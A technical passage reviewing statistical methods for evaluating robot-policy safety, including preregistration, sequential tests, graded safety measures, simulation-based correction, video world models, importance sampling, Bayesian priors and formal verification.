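Published robotics reports often contain too little information to rule out selective reporting. In 2024, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* criticised robotics papers for giving success rates with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. It added that researchers rarely release data from their evaluation runs. These are informed judgements by experienced researchers, but the paper doesn't count how many studies have each problem.

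Later audits found similar gaps. Abuelsamen found papers with no trial counts, and eight whose released code used a different training objective from the one they described, so even published code may not show exactly what a team did. Jiang and colleagues could rerun only a few policies for some of their checks, because most developers don't release both the trained model and the script that produced its scores. These gaps have many innocent explanations and aren't evidence of misconduct.

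### Plans, logs and outside testers

The most direct remedy is for the team to write down, before the test, the checkpoint, the tasks, the number of trials, the definition of a violation and the rules for excluding runs. The team then registers this plan where outsiders can check its date.

*Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026), a study of small computer chips, gives an example of a detailed plan, registered publicly 11 days before the earliest recorded training run. The plan specified four statistical tests and included rules for failed runs, extra training runs and later amendments. The paper reports its departures from the plan and separates planned analyses from exploratory ones.

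Robotics researchers have started to do something similar. For *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting when a robot policy will fail, researchers saved their real-robot test plans to a private repository before looking at the results, and logged when they first viewed each result. The paper discloses that they saved one plan for real-robot data about two hours after seeing the result, and that for some later checks the record can't show whether the plan was saved before the result was seen.

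This is unusually candid, but a public register would be stronger evidence. A team with a private repository could prepare several tests and publish only the one that went well, whereas a public register would keep the abandoned tests visible.

Software can enforce an experiment's plan. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a study of programming tools, the experiment wouldn't start unless the plan exactly matched the saved version. The rules also forbade repeating a valid run in search of a better result. A robot's controller could enforce a test plan the same way, and it could number every run automatically so that a missing run would leave a gap in the sequence.

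Studies should also record the data they exclude. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of language models, lists every set of data its team excluded, along with the reason and what happened to the data. One entry covers 100 responses that were all unusable because a setting never reached the server. A robot study could keep a similar list, with a video of each excluded run.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) shows that thorough records are possible on a small budget. Cowling ran 1,340 scored trials on a low-cost arm over 17 days, recorded the joint positions, commands and both camera views for each one, and checked the human scores against the recordings. The paper reports a training method that succeeded in only 4 of 110 trials as well as the version that succeeded in 130 of 200, and it explains why he stopped testing some policies early.

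Cowling's repeated tests also show why complete records matter. When he ran two sets of ten trials on the same checkpoint, the results differed by two successes on average. Someone who always reported the better set would therefore overstate the true average by about one success in ten trials.

Complete records also make it easier to handle mistakes discovered later. The Toyota team found an error in its training process after finishing its evaluations. It kept the results and disclosed that the error may have affected some of them, which is much better than quietly replacing the runs that looked worst.

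Outside evaluators take some choices away from the developer. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* recommends that a behaviour's designer write the success criteria and somebody else do the scoring, which helps expose unclear definitions. It also advises against using the people who recorded the demonstrations as evaluators, because they know how to arrange the scene for the best result.

*RoboArena* (2025) uses evaluators at seven academic institutions, who choose their own tasks and compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which. This makes it much harder for a developer to pick favourable conditions. However, the comparisons only rank the policies, and the best-ranked one could still be unsafe. A version for testing safety would need to record violations and define the conditions from which the evaluators draw their tests.

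Results from different laboratories can also be hard to compare. According to *AutoEval*, policies are so sensitive to lighting and camera angles that researchers struggle to reproduce a robot setup elsewhere, even with the same hardware and objects. If an outside team finds more violations, the developer may blame the new setup. The developer may be right, but safety results that hold only in its own laboratory don't support a general safety claim.

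### Freedom to explore

Researchers can reasonably object that fixed plans would hinder discovery. They often don't know which tasks or measurements will be informative until they have watched the robot, and a plan written too early could commit them to a bad test. Xu and colleagues report that they changed their evaluation and added training runs after seeing their first results, and they call the study exploratory.

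Researchers can explore as much as they like if they then freeze the policy, register a plan and run new trials as a separate confirmatory test. The paper can still report the earlier runs as exploration, but they don't count towards the bound.

The extra work is often modest. At 2.5 minutes of labour per trial, the 59 clean trials needed for an upper bound below 5% take about 2.5 hours, and the 299 needed for a bound below 1% take about 12.5 hours.

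If the robot commits a violation during the confirmatory test, the team can fix the policy and test again, but it should publish both tests. Otherwise, the team could repeat the test until there are no violations and publish only that one.

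## Sequential tests and graded safety measures

Hardware trials are slow, so testers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear and to learn more from each trial. A sequential test lets them stop early without raising the error rate. A graded safety measure records how close the robot came to a violation, or how bad the violation was, instead of only whether one occurred. Both can greatly shorten a comparison between two policies, but showing that violations are rare still requires many trials without a violation.

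### Why repeated checks inflate false positives

An ordinary test has a 5% error rate only if testers analyse the results once, after a preset number of trials. Used alone, each of the earlier plans for a 5% limit (no violations in 59 trials, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124) has at most a 5% chance of passing a policy whose true violation rate is exactly 5%.

A team that starts with the first plan and falls back on the second after a violation will pass this policy 7.5% of the time. Allowing the third plan as well raises this to 9.3%. The pass rate rises because the team stops after lucky runs but continues after unlucky ones. With unlimited trials and a check after each one, the policy would be certain to pass eventually. This happens even if the team reports every trial, so unplanned stopping can mislead even an honest team.

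Comparisons between policies have the same problem. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) simulated thousands of comparisons between equally good policies, with up to 500 trials each. Running Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, after every trial produced false winners more often than the 5% limit allows.

### STEP and its error budget

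The same paper proposes a sequential test called STEP. The tester first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. Both policies then run once per round, and after each round the tester either declares a winner or continues. If the tester reaches the maximum without declaring a winner, the result is undecided.

Software works out the stopping rule before the first trial. It spreads the permitted error evenly over the rounds, so a 5% limit and a maximum of 50 rounds allow 0.1 percentage points per round. For each round, it calculates how likely two equally good policies would be to reach each possible pair of success counts. It then makes as many of these pairs stopping points as the error allowed so far permits. Nobody knows the policies' true success rate, so the software checks the limit for about 100 possible rates.

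| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after short or long training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Wiping up a spill, with unfamiliar or familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with more or less clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, two different VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |
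| Stacking cubes, in simulation | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The ranges for the towel and the spill come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials. The choice of maximum made little difference, so a tester can set a high one without needing many more trials when the answer is obvious. Snyder and colleagues calculated these stopping points afterwards from complete sets of 50 trials. The towel trials also repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so the quick decision is little evidence about other arrangements.

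In the carrot results, the policies had similar success rates. The paper estimates that even an ideal method, told the true success rates in advance, would need about 500 trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting either difference.

Cube stacking is the most relevant case for safety. It measures success, but the arithmetic would be the same for two policies with violation rates of 0% and 3%. At a strict 1% error limit, STEP needed 225 trials per policy, 32% fewer than the 329 needed by the next best sequential method. That is the largest reduction claimed in the paper, but 225 trials is still far more than most hardware studies run.

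### Betting on graded scores

STEP works only with yes-or-no outcomes. *Beyond Binary Success*, a 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, introduces a test called N-SCORE that accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task's steps the robot completed.

The method resembles a gambler betting that the new policy is better. The evidence starts at 1. After each round, the tester updates it:

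new evidence = old evidence × [1 + ξ(r1 − r0)]

Here r1 is the new policy's score, r0 is the old policy's score, and ξ is the share of the evidence at stake, between 0 and 1. The software may adjust ξ between rounds using only earlier results. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.9 against 0.4, the evidence is multiplied by 1.25, or by 0.75 if the scores are reversed.

If the new policy is no better, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and the evidence doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every round and declare the new policy better once the evidence reaches 20, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Unlike STEP, this method needs no maximum number of trials. It does require independent trials, so ten runs in one scene are no more informative than in an ordinary test.

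Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to data from the Toyota Research Institute's study of two-armed robots. On five hardware tasks, the original plan of 50 trials per policy on each task required 500 in total. STEP, using success or failure, would have needed 376. N-SCORE, using partial credit for the same runs, would have needed 286, 43% fewer than the original plan and 24% fewer than STEP. The paper's headline savings of 70% and 50% come from simulated tasks, where the original plan required 2,000 trials, STEP 1,280 and N-SCORE 598. Savings over the original plan depend partly on how many trials that plan happened to include. An older betting method did slightly better than N-SCORE on the hardware tasks, with 260 trials, so most of the benefit there came from partial credit.

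The paper's most striking comparison uses real-robot data from *RoboArena*. When trials were scored by graded task progress, N-SCORE could distinguish the weakest of four policies after 18 trials. When they were scored only as success or failure, the tests needed around 80 trials to distinguish it from one of the others. However, the policies differed by about 30 percentage points in progress and only about 20 in success, so the graded test had a larger difference to detect. The paper also doesn't say explicitly that both counts refer to the same pair of policies. A simulated fruit-separation task gives a cleaner comparison, with 18 trials per policy needed under partial credit and 77 under success or failure.

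These figures all concern task performance, and we shouldn't expect the same reduction in trials for safety. A graded test can show that one policy has a better average score than another, but that policy could still commit more violations.

### Why clean tests take just as long

The betting method can also test a single policy's violation rate. Suppose the tester wants to rule out rates of p0 or higher and bets that the true rate is zero. A clean trial has a probability of 1 if the rate is zero and 1 − p0 if the rate is p0, so each clean trial multiplies the evidence by 1/(1 − p0). The evidence must still reach 20:

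[1/(1 − p0)]^n ≥ 20

For p0 = 5%, each clean trial multiplies the evidence by about 1.053, and the total passes 20 on trial 59. For p0 = 1%, passing 20 takes 299 trials. The fixed test requires the same numbers of trials, roughly 3/p0.

A different stopping rule can't reduce the number of clean trials needed. If a test accepts a policy after n clean trials, a policy with a violation rate of p0 will pass with probability at least (1 − p0)^n. Keeping that probability to 5% requires the same n, however the tester analyses the results.

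A tester who bets on a violation rate of exactly zero also loses all accumulated evidence at the first violation. Betting on a rate of 1% allows for a few violations but slows the test. In a test to rule out a rate of 5%, each clean trial then multiplies the evidence by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each violation multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

| Violations before passing | Trials in a fixed plan | Trials in the sequential test |
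|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

The sequential test needs about a fifth to a quarter more trials in each row, but the tester doesn't have to choose a row in advance.

Early stopping saves many more trials when a policy is unsafe. If a plan requires 59 clean trials, the tester can stop at the first violation because the policy has already failed. Testing would take about ten trials on average for a policy with a 10% violation rate, but all 59 for a policy that never violates the safety criterion.

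Large differences between policies also show up quickly. If the tester stakes 90% of the evidence in each round on the new policy being safer, each round in which only the old policy commits a violation multiplies the evidence by 1.9. Five such rounds are enough if the new policy commits no violations. In the hardware tests by Chen and colleagues, π0 completed dangerous instructions 39.6% of the time before refusal training. At that rate, five violations would take about 13 rounds on average, compared with about 100 if the old policy's violation rate were 5%.

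But stopping after 13 rounds would leave the new policy with only 13 clean trials and an upper bound of 20.6% on its violation rate. A claim of low risk would require more trials, even though the comparison does not.

### What graded safety measures record

A robot that passes 1 cm from a person's hand and one that stays 30 cm away both count as having no collision. Recording the minimum distance distinguishes them. Other graded measures include the peak force of a contact and the time the robot spends in a hazardous region, such as within 10 cm of a person. Chen and colleagues use a coarser graded measure in simulation, with stages that run from attempting a hazard to completing it.

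Collision counts can also mislead when collisions do occur. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeuronsGym*, a framework for testing wheeled robots, that a robot on a longer route has more opportunities to collide, so its count rises even if it drives no less safely. They propose a score that accounts for both collisions and path length. A robot that slides along a wall may register only one collision, but measuring time in contact would distinguish a long scrape from a brief touch.

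*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates graded scores from safety rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that a measurement must satisfy over time. One rule requires the contact force to stay below 200 newtons throughout a run. The margin is the limit minus the peak force, so a run that peaks at 150 newtons has a margin of +50 and one that peaks at 500 has a margin of −300. A negative margin is a violation. Other rules limit how far the robot may move a bystander object (5 mm) or tilt an object it is carrying (15 degrees), unless the task requires it.

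Newtons and millimetres can't be averaged together, so the benchmark converts each violation to a severity between 0 and 1. For force, 200 newtons scores 0 and 400 or more scores 1. A run's severity is that of its worst violation. The scale distinguishes a contact of 201 newtons, which scores 0.005, from one of 500, which scores 1. But every run without a violation scores 0, no matter how close it came to a limit, so anyone who wants to learn from a hardware test without violations needs the original margins.

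Differences in average severity can also come from the scoring rules rather than from how hard a robot hits things. In tabletop simulations, the VLAs OpenVLA-7B and π0 broke a rule in 22.6% and 22.5% of runs, but their average severities were 0.174 and 0.140. The benchmark gives every collision between parts of the robot's own arm the maximum severity, even a light touch. OpenVLA-7B had such collisions in about 7% of runs and π0 in about 2%, which is enough to account for the whole difference in average severity.

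Publishing the underlying measurements lets readers apply their own limits. In the tabletop simulations, the average share of runs that broke no rule was 78.1% with the 200-newton limit, 60.9% at 100 newtons and 87.0% at 500 newtons. If a paper reported only violations at 200 newtons, readers who needed a stricter limit, for example to protect fragile kitchenware, could not calculate the 100-newton figure.

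Measuring margins on a real robot is harder. Fan and colleagues' rules require nine signals. Standard robot hardware provides three directly, five need calibration or additional modelling, and the last, the movement of bystander objects, needs external tracking. Their hardware test used a low-cost arm without force sensors, so one author labelled videos for two kinds of violation. The arm completed its task in 26 runs, 4 of which were unsafe. This shows that unsafe successes happen on hardware too, but the video labels provide no graded data.

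Fan and colleagues also checked whether policies looked safe only because the robot stayed still. They found that, for each policy and set of tasks, at most 7.2% of runs passed without the robot touching anything.

### Two clean records with different clearances

Suppose two policies each reach past a vase 20 times without touching it, and a tracking system records the closest distance in each trial. Policy A averages 12 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Policy B averages 5 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm.

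The distances distinguish the policies even though the collision counts are identical. The average distances differ by 7 cm, with a standard error of about 0.8 cm, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A sequential test would also find the difference quickly. If the tester caps distances at 20 cm, divides them by 20 and stakes 90% of the evidence each round, the average difference multiplies the evidence by about 1.3 per round. The evidence would pass 20 after 11 rounds if every round showed that difference.

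Using these distances to estimate how often each policy would hit the vase requires an assumption about how they are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a collision corresponds to the part of the curve at or below zero. Zero is 4 standard deviations below Policy A's average and 2.5 below Policy B's.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Upper bound from the collision count | 13.9% | 13.9% |
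| Estimated collision rate from the normal curve | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| Upper bound if the normal curve is correct | about 0.2% | about 4% |

The last row allows for the error in estimating the average and spread from only 20 trials. Even so, Policy A's bound falls from 13.9% to about 0.2%. Establishing that bound by counting collisions would take about 1,500 collision-free trials. The improvement comes from assuming that the curve has the right shape at distances nobody observed.

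### Extrapolating from near misses

That assumption matters most for the policy that looks safest. If the distances follow a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape but produces more extreme values, Policy B's estimated collision rate doubles to 1.2%, while Policy A's rises about 75-fold, from 0.003% to 0.24%. Twenty trials are too few to determine which distribution is right.

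Statisticians often fit a separate curve to only the most extreme observations, because typical trials may provide little information about rare ones. This can work well with hundreds or thousands of trials. In a test with 20 trials, the most extreme tenth is two near misses, far too few to fit a curve.

Collisions may have a different cause from near misses, and more trials wouldn't solve this deeper problem. Suppose Policy A steers around every vase it sees, but fails to detect a glass vase in 2% of trials and hits it each time. There is a 67% chance that 20 trials would include no such failure. The recorded distances would then measure only how well the robot avoids objects it detects. The normal curve would give a collision rate of 0.003%, when the true rate is about 2%. If Policy B's only risk were the 0.6% from cutting corners too closely, A would collide more often than B, even though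 A's average distance is more than twice B's.

The bound from the collision count is still valid in this case because it doesn't depend on why collisions happen. It is much weaker than the estimate from the curve, but it accounts for collisions with the undetected vase.

Force can be an even poorer basis for extrapolation. A robot that touches nothing records zero force, which gives no indication of how hard it would hit something. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, violations of the force limits typically lasted between one and four control steps, or 50 to 200 milliseconds, with little gradual decline in the margin beforehand. Tilted and displaced objects, by contrast, typically stayed beyond their limits for more than a second. These results suggest that a force reading well below the limit gives little assurance that the force will stay below it in the next moment. They describe changes within a run,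 though, so peak forces from many runs might still help to predict violations.

Developers can make extrapolation more credible by recording whether the robot detected the obstacle in each trial. They can then use the distances to estimate the risk when detection works, and count detection failures separately. But if the robot detected the vase in all 20 trials, the upper bound on its rate of missed detections is 13.9%, the same as the collision bound that the distances seemed to improve.

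## Adding simulation, stress tests and other evidence to a few hardware trials

A team that can run only 50 hardware trials can still simulate thousands more or search for the scenes where the robot is most likely to fail. It can also use what engineers knew before the test, or prove properties of part of the software. These methods can add information, but they rely on assumptions about the physical robot that a few dozen hardware trials can check only weakly when safety violations are rare.

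### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* proposes SureSim, a method that uses hardware trials to measure how wrong a simulator is. SureSim adapts a technique from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which suits problems such as classifying galaxies. In that case, people label a few images, software labels all of them, and comparing the two sets of labels on the images that have both reveals how large the software's errors are.

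For a robot, the tester draws scenes from the conditions the claim is about and rebuilds them in simulation. The tester then picks some at random and runs those on hardware too. The estimate is

real average ≈ average of the extra simulated trials + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

The last term removes the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor.

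The SureSim team took a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp. Over 60 paired objects, with five physical runs each, the policy averaged 0.246 on hardware and 0.188 in simulation, a difference of 0.058. Adding that difference to the policy's average of 0.174 on 700 extra simulated objects gives a corrected estimate of 0.232. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from hardware alone.

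How much a simulator helps depends on whether it predicts the outcome of individual trials. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the variance of the difference between a real outcome Y and a predicted outcome f:

Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2Cov(Y, f)

If Y and f are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and subtracting the simulated score only adds noise. The SureSim experiments included such a case.

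| Policy and test | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance after subtracting simulated scores | Hardware trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last row, π0 almost always succeeded, the simulator could not predict its few failures, and using the simulator doubled the variance. A safety test with rare violations is much more like this row than the other two.

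Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce the damage by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight that shrinks as the correlation weakens. With n paired trials, k extra simulated trials and a correlation of ρ, the best weight gives a variance of

[Var(Y)/n] × [1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)]

With unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.7 between simulated and real results reduces the variance of the estimate by 49%, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by 9%. For a self-driving car's closest distance to other vehicles at intersections, using 781 extra simulated events alongside 138 real ones cut the variance by 82.9%. The simulator reconstructed scenes from real drives, which probably helped. For a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, the correlation was 0.07, and 400 extra simulated trials cut the variance by 0.3%.

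The tester also has to estimate the weight from the same few hardware trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the weighted method beats hardware alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 pairs. It also finds that using the same pairs to choose the weight and calculate the interval tends to make the interval too narrow.

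These methods estimate the performance of one policy. Snyder and colleagues point out that the methods don't address comparisons between policies, so they would need to be extended to support a claim that safety training made a robot safer.

### When no paired trial contains a violation

Suppose a team runs 50 paired trials and sees no violations on hardware, while the simulator shows violations in three of the same scenes (6%). In 2,000 extra simulated trials, the violation rate is 4%. The corrected estimate is 4% + (0% − 6%) = −2%, which is impossible. This result shows only that the simulator was too pessimistic in these 50 scenes.

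The weighted method does no better, because the real outcomes never vary. Their covariance with the simulated outcomes is therefore zero, so the weight is zero and the simulation has no effect on the estimate. The calculated variance is also zero, which would give an interval from 0% to 0%, the same error that the normal approximation makes after a test with no failures. SureSim avoids this error because its intervals are valid for any number of trials.

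Hardware trials without violations are more misleading when the simulator also shows none. The correction is then zero, so the simulator seems accurate, even though one that omits a hazard altogether, such as glass that the robot's sensors can't detect, would produce the same result. Extra simulated trials can't reveal such a hazard. With 60 pairs of trials and no violations, the upper bound on the rate of violations that the simulator misses is 4.9%, the same as from 60 hardware trials alone.

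Even a fairly good simulator only modestly reduces the variance of a violation rate estimated from hardware trials. Suppose violations occur in 2% of scenes both on hardware and in simulation, and half of the hardware violations happen in scenes where the simulator also shows one. The correlation is then 0.49, so unlimited simulation would remove at most 24% of the variance.

Graded safety measures, such as distance or force, suit this method better because every paired trial shows how far the simulated value was from the real one. Luo and colleagues got their largest improvement with a distance measure rather than a collision count. But they caution that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe outcomes.

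### Video models as simulators

Conventional simulators need a 3D model of each object and equations for how it moves. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by a Google DeepMind team, uses a video model instead. The team further trained Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on robot recordings. Given images from the robot's four cameras and its planned movements, the model generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. People then score the video.

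The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. In the main comparison, they tested eight versions of a policy, each on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The team also edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects, then built matching real scenes. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86.

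To test safety, the team generated scenes with a hazard that neither the image nor the instruction would reveal alone. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it shut a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

This is good evidence that a video model can find real hazards without endangering anybody. But the team doesn't report how many predicted hazards it tried to reproduce, how many didn't occur, or how often the real robot was unsafe in scenes the model had predicted to be safe. The last figure matters most for a claim of low risk. The team also acknowledges that the model simulates contact poorly, particularly with small objects, and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere.

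Several 2026 projects report similar comparisons for task performance. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers usually measure agreement by the correlation between real and predicted success rates and by a score for ranking errors. Neither measures whether the predicted rates are accurate. In *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes automatically, three policies succeeded at storing a marker in 48%, 60% and 32% of real trials, but in 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated ones. The correlation was still 0.915, and the simulation ranked the policies in the correct order. That is enough to choose the best policy, but an equally large error in a violation rate would make the safety estimate useless.

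The direction of the error also varies. *DreamFAR* (2026) ran 32 real and 32 simulated episodes for each policy and task, and its simulator tended to overstate progress. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models tested made tasks easier than they really were. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) predicted a success rate of 13.9% for a policy that never succeeded on hardware and 69.4% for one that succeeded 87.1% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that simulation will underestimate a policy's success.

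*DreamTrue* (2026) reports that when a robot failed to grasp an object, the baseline video models often showed it completing the task anyway. This is especially worrying for safety because a model that replaces failures with typical successes could also leave out a collision. DreamTrue's training reduced the average error in success rates, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but even a 7-point error is large compared with a violation rate of 1%.

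*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement, a correlation of 0.983 across six policies and 90 matched sessions. However, its video model received each policy's action sequence along with the starting image. The policy never had to react to generated images, so the test doesn't show whether errors would build up if it did. A language model also judged success from the videos. Gao and colleagues warn that such evaluations combine the video model's errors with the judge's, so a safety test could miss a violation either because the video omits it or because the judge overlooks it.

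### Searching for failures, then reweighting them

Testers can create rare hazards instead of waiting for them to occur. *RedVLA* (2026) began with three ordinary tasks on which its policies succeeded more than 90% of the time. The team then put a knife on the target object and cups along the arm's path. The robot grasped the knife or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task.

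This is strong evidence of a weakness, but the 80% figure applies only to scenes the team designed to provoke it. If such a scene came up once in 1,000 household tasks, it would add about 0.08 percentage points to the robot's overall violation rate. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports one physical trial on each of five tasks for a robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra, and explicitly treats the failures as evidence that the risks are real, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

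Importance sampling can estimate the overall violation rate from targeted tests if the testers know how often each condition occurs in normal use. Suppose a glass stands in the robot's path in 2% of household tasks. The robot breaks the glass in 20% of those tasks and commits a violation in 0.1% of the others, so the overall violation rate is about 0.5%. A test of 100 ordinary tasks would include about two with a glass in the path and have a 61% chance of showing no violations.

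A targeted test could run 50 trials with a glass and 50 without. A typical result would be ten violations with the glass and none without it. The raw rate is 10%, about twenty times too high. Weighting each group by how often it occurs gives

2% × 10/50 + 98% × 0/50 = 0.4%

This is close to the true rate, and the test has almost no chance of missing the danger from glasses. It bounds the risk from everything else much less tightly. The 50 trials without a glass had no violations, which still leaves an upper bound of 5.8% for those conditions. The weighted sum of the two groups' bounds is about 6.3%, nearly all of it from the group without a glass. A single violation in that group would raise the estimate from 0.4% to about 2.4%, because each of its trials represents so much of normal use.

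The weights can be wrong too. If the testers watched 200 household tasks and saw a glass in the way in four of them, the 95% interval for how often this happens runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the testers knew exactly how often the robot breaks a glass that is in the way, the estimated contribution of glasses to the violation rate could range from 0.1% to 1%.

Running the targeted trials in simulation removes the shortage of trials but adds the simulator's errors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that accelerated tests of this kind typically need validated models or very detailed data. The SureSim team similarly criticizes rare-event simulation for self-driving cars because a poor model of real traffic biases the resulting guarantee.

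Failures found by search alone have no such weights. Suppose software tries 1,000 kitchen layouts, each time moving objects towards positions that caused trouble before, and finds 40 in which the robot hits something. The 4% figure depends on the quality of the search, because a better one would find more failures in the same robot. If layouts like those 40 make up 0.3% of real kitchens and the robot always fails in them, its violation rate is at least 0.3%. The search provides no upper bound, because nobody knows how many dangerous layouts it missed.

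### Evidence from before the test

Engineers often know something about a system before testing it, but they can rarely justify a complete prior, such as the uniform prior used earlier. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. In an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an assessor says only that they are 80% confident the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

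Suppose the claim is that a robot's violation rate is at most 1%. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior puts the assessor's 80% at a rate of exactly 0.1% and the other 20% just above 1%. Confidence in the claim is then

0.8 × 0.999^n / (0.8 × 0.999^n + 0.2 × 0.99^n)

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is below 0.1% | Confidence that it is at most 1%, after 20 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
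|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 326 |
| 80% | 82.7% | 173 |
| 90% | 91.5% | 83 |
| 95% | 95.8% | 0 |

Well-founded prior confidence can save many trials, since a test with no prior needs 299. But 20 clean trials raise confidence by less than five percentage points in every row, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the prior.

If the test contains a violation, the assessor must also state the lowest rate they consider plausible. Otherwise the least favourable prior puts the assessor's 80% at a rate of exactly zero, which a single violation rules out. Engineers can argue that the software in some simple protection systems may have no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects that assumption for self-driving software because that software relies on imperfect machine learning, and the same objection applies to a VLA.

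Past results are also hard to reuse. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability tests to use the same software version. It says data from earlier versions of learned components is probably unusable, because nobody can explain what changed inside them. A developer who retrains a policy may therefore lose the basis for the prior. Salako and Muhammad likewise tie each claim to a fixed set of conditions, such as one software version, dry daylight and a narrow speed range.

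Salako and Muhammad also show that incomplete records can lead an assessor to a dangerously optimistic conclusion, even when the assessor tries to interpret the data conservatively. They consider a safety monitor whose log shows that it failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. A robot log that records only "failed run" omits the same kind of detail.

### Proofs about part of the software

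Formal verification can cover situations that no test happened to include. Corsi and colleagues use it on FEARL, the design that collided in none of its 18 filtered hardware trials. The full policy is far too large to verify, but the small network that chooses the action has only two layers of 32 units. The verification software asks whether there is an input x for which

P(x) and Q(N(x))

are both true. Here N is the network, P describes a situation, such as an obstacle close ahead, and Q describes a forbidden response, such as driving forward. If no such input exists, the network obeys the rule throughout that situation.

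The proof covers every possible message from the large network to the small one, which even 20,000 hardware trials could not do. This is possible because each number in the message must lie between −1 and 1. The small network therefore still satisfies the rule if the large one misinterprets an instruction or detects an object that isn't there.

The software finds the safe regions partly by sampling, so the certificate guarantees only that, with high probability, at most a small share of the certified region is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues prove that the violation rate also depends on where the robot spends its time. If 0.1% of the region were unsafe and the robot's inputs could be up to 50 times as dense there as on average, their bound would permit violations in about 5% of time steps.

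The proof also covers only how the network responds to sensor readings, and those readings can miss obstacles. FEARL's indoor robot uses 11 distance readings across 180 degrees. If each one measures a single direction, neighbouring beams are about 6 cm apart at a distance of 20 cm, so a thin chair leg could stand between them. The robot could then hit the chair even though the network followed its rule. The proof behind the AEGIS filter has a similar gap, since errors in identifying and locating obstacles caused most of the collisions in simulations with the filter.

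A verified rule is therefore good evidence about one component. To support a claim about the whole robot, engineers also need to know how often the sensors miss obstacles, whether the robot can stop in time, and which harms the rule doesn't cover. For example, a rule about distance would not prevent the robot from pouring bleach into a glass.

| Evidence | Assumption about sensors and scoring | Assumption about models | Assumption about deployment |
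|---|---|---|---|
| Paired simulation | Testers detect violations on hardware | No accuracy needed for a valid estimate, but a good correlation needed for savings | Paired and extra scenes both represent future use |
| Video model alone | Generated images match what the cameras would show | The model predicts contact and rare failures correctly | Starting images include the relevant hazards |
| Importance sampling | Testers detect violations in each condition | Simulated behaviour, if used, matches the real robot's | The frequency of each condition is known |
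| Conservative Bayesian inference | Logs record every violation and its type | The prior is justified and the software is unchanged | Conditions stay the same as in the test |
| Formal verification | Readings are accurate and cover the hazard | The robot carries out commands as expected | The verified rules cover the harms that matter |

### The circularity objection

Suppose a developer trains a policy in simulation to keep away from people, then reports no failures in 20 hardware trials and 10,000 trials in the same simulator. The simulated trials are evidence about the physical robot only if the policy behaves on hardware as it does in simulation. Using them to support a claim that the policy's caution transfers to hardware is circular, because it assumes a large part of what the claim is supposed to establish.

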